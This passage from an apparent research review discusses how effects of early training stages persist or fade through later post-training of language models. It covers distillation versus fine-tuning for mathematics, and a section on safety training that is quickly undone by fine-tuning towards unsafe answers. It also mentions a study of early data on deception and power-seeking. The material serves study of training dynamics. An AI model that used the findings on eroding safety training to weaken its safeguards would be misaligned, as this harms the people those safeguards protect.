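A similar hidden difference appears in mathematical ability. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a 4-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning either by supervised fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter teacher's correct solutions or by on-policy distillation from the same teacher.

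The fine-tuned students started reinforcement learning slightly more accurate on average than the distilled ones. After the same 260 steps of GRPO, the distilled students scored between 38.5% and 43.1% on seven mathematics and science tests, while the fine-tuned students scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, and the gap was still growing. Each range covers students with different amounts of preparation, not repeated runs with new seeds.

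Aphale and Liu found that heavily fine-tuned models had lower entropy and gained less from reinforcement learning, but low entropy does not explain why the fine-tuned students finished behind the distilled ones here. The two groups' starting entropies overlapped, and some fine-tuned students started with higher entropy than distilled ones and still finished behind. Acikgoz and colleagues think distillation may help because the student practises on its own attempts, as it does in reinforcement learning.

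They also ran the stages in reverse order. A student that had reinforcement learning first reached 38.5%, and distillation from the 14-billion-parameter teacher then lowered that to 28.4%. A student with no preparation reached 29.2% after the same distillation, so the last stage had erased the gain from the first. The reversal wasn't exact, because the first stage used one set of problems and the last stage another, whichever method came first. Still, the student moved closer to its teacher throughout, so the distillation was working as designed while accuracy fell.

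The usual fine-tuning stage may also change what reinforcement learning does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints. It worked even on very early checkpoints, and often did as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning first, it widened the range of answers the model could produce. The narrowing that sceptics describe, in which training only makes existing answers more likely, appeared only when fine-tuning came first. If that holds for larger models, some of the dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds behaviour is about the effects of the fine-tuning before it.

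### Alignment that rebounds

Even if a later stage reverses an earlier one, the model may not return to where it started. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards safe answers, then towards unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost most of it within a few steps of training on ordinary data.

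The first stage still had an effect after later training seemed to have overridden it. In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first stage's data again, starting each one from a point where its score was close to the original baseline. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster. This held for safe answers, harmful answers, and positive or negative sentiment in film reviews, with three seeds each.

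Their theory suggests how two models with equal scores can learn at different speeds. In its simplest form, for one-word answers where learning about one word doesn't affect the others, a small update changes the chance S of a safe answer in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

Here a is the distribution of the model's safe answers over the possible words, b is the distribution of its unsafe answers, and p is the distribution in the training data. The first sum is the pull of the data, which Huang and colleagues call the driving force. The other two terms depend only on the model's current state and make up the rebound force.

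Suppose two models each give a safe answer 10% of the time, with their unsafe answers spread evenly over ten words. The new data always uses the same safe word. The bracketed term is 0.99 if the first model's safe answers all use that word, and 0.18 if the second model's are spread evenly over ten words, including that one. Although both models give unsafe answers 90% of the time, the first initially recovers 5.5 times as fast.

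The same formula predicts that safety learned from a narrow set of answers will be fragile. When S is high, the a² term lowers it, and that term is largest when the safe answers are alike. In the experiments, models trained on a single refusal template lost safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the next stage was ordinary instruction data. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure a and b directly in models of this size, so the results agree with the theory but don't test its mechanism. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, and the rebound may work differently in training with a reward.

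### Early checkpoints that predict the end

If early checkpoints predict how a run will end, it is tempting to conclude that the early stage decided it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found a striking regularity of this kind. They took the change ΔW that reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix and split it into separate directions:

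$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Keeping only the largest term, scaled up to the size of the whole change, recovered about 99% of the model's reasoning performance on average. This term also moved in a nearly straight line during training, so extending the line from early checkpoints gave an estimate of the final weights. The table gives an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six tests before and after this extrapolation.

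| Training method | 10% of the run | 40% of the run | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6%, extended to 46.5% | 46.3%, extended to 53.3% | 53.4% |
| GRPO | 39.4%, extended to 43.4% | 45.3%, extended to 49.4% | 51.5% |
| RLOO | 39.9%, extended to 43.7% | 46.4%, extended to 48.5% | 50.8% |

Predictions from 40% of the run were good, but those from 10% were much worse. The method also used some information from the finished run, because Cai and colleagues measured each checkpoint's accuracy relative to the fully trained model's and extended the line to the point where the two would be equal.

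Even a perfect prediction from the early stage would not show that the early stage was the cause. Suppose that in every run, a model closes half the remaining distance to a score of 50 every 100 updates. A model that starts at 0 has 25 points after 100 updates, and anyone who knows the rule can predict its score at any later time. If it loses 10 points at update 100, it is 5 points behind at update 200 and only 0.6 behind at update 500. Its early score predicts its final score almost perfectly, but changing the early score makes almost no difference because training on the same reward still brings the model close to 50.

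Cai and colleagues never changed the early part of a run while keeping the rest the same, and they kept the reward fixed during each run. Their straight lines may come from a constant pull throughout training. Testing this would require perturbing the model early on and checking whether it returned to its line.

### What separates the results

| Study | Size of model | Early difference | Later training | Measure | What remained |
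|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | Good examples, 1% of pretraining | SFT, DPO | Two-choice dilemmas | 25-point gap |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340M tokens after pretraining | SFT, reinforcement learning | Dilemmas, chat, agent tasks | Small gap on dilemmas, no consistent gap elsewhere |
| Lu and colleagues | 1B | Last 500M tokens, 1% of earlier training | SFT, then DPO or GRPO | Loss of refusals | 8 to 11 points, if the safety text came last |
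| Bhatia and colleagues | 3B to 8B | Choice of SFT data | PPO, DPO or SimPO | Stance on contested topics | Most of it, unless later data opposed it |
| Liu and colleagues | 8B | Partisan SFT, 0–100% Democratic answers | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Agreement with each party | Little after SFT, more after DPO or GRPO |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | 4B | SFT or distillation | 260 steps of GRPO | Mathematics and science | Distilled students ahead |
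| Huang and colleagues | 2B to 8B | Length of first SFT stage | Opposite SFT, then the first data again | Speed of relearning | Faster relearning |
| Cai and colleagues | 8B in the table above | None, early stage not varied | Rest of the same run | Final accuracy | No causal test |

The largest model shows the weakest effect, but it also had a small dose relative to its likely length of pretraining, a different kind of post-training and harder tests. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear whether size explains the weaker effect.

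Whether later training opposes an early tendency explains more about whether it lasts. Early opinions persisted through standard preference data that hardly addressed them, but at least partly gave way to data that contradicted them. The 25-point gap that Tice and colleagues found may have persisted for the same reason, since their post-training barely addressed deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training that targeted those behaviors might leave a much smaller gap, or closing the gap might take a lopsided dataset, as with DPO on partisan models.

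How long an early stage's effect lasts depends on the later training method as well as the data. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with GRPO can't teach a model an answer it never gives. If an early stage removes an answer altogether, the effect should therefore last longer when reinforcement learning follows than when fine-tuning does, as it did with the partisan models.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In four of the studies, models with similar scores differed after further training. The safety-text model kept more of its refusals, the distilled students learned more mathematics, the converted Democrats switched back more easily, and the models with a longer first stage relearned faster. Testing the models only before this further training would have missed most of these differences and made the earlier training look harmless even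 when its effects were about to appear.
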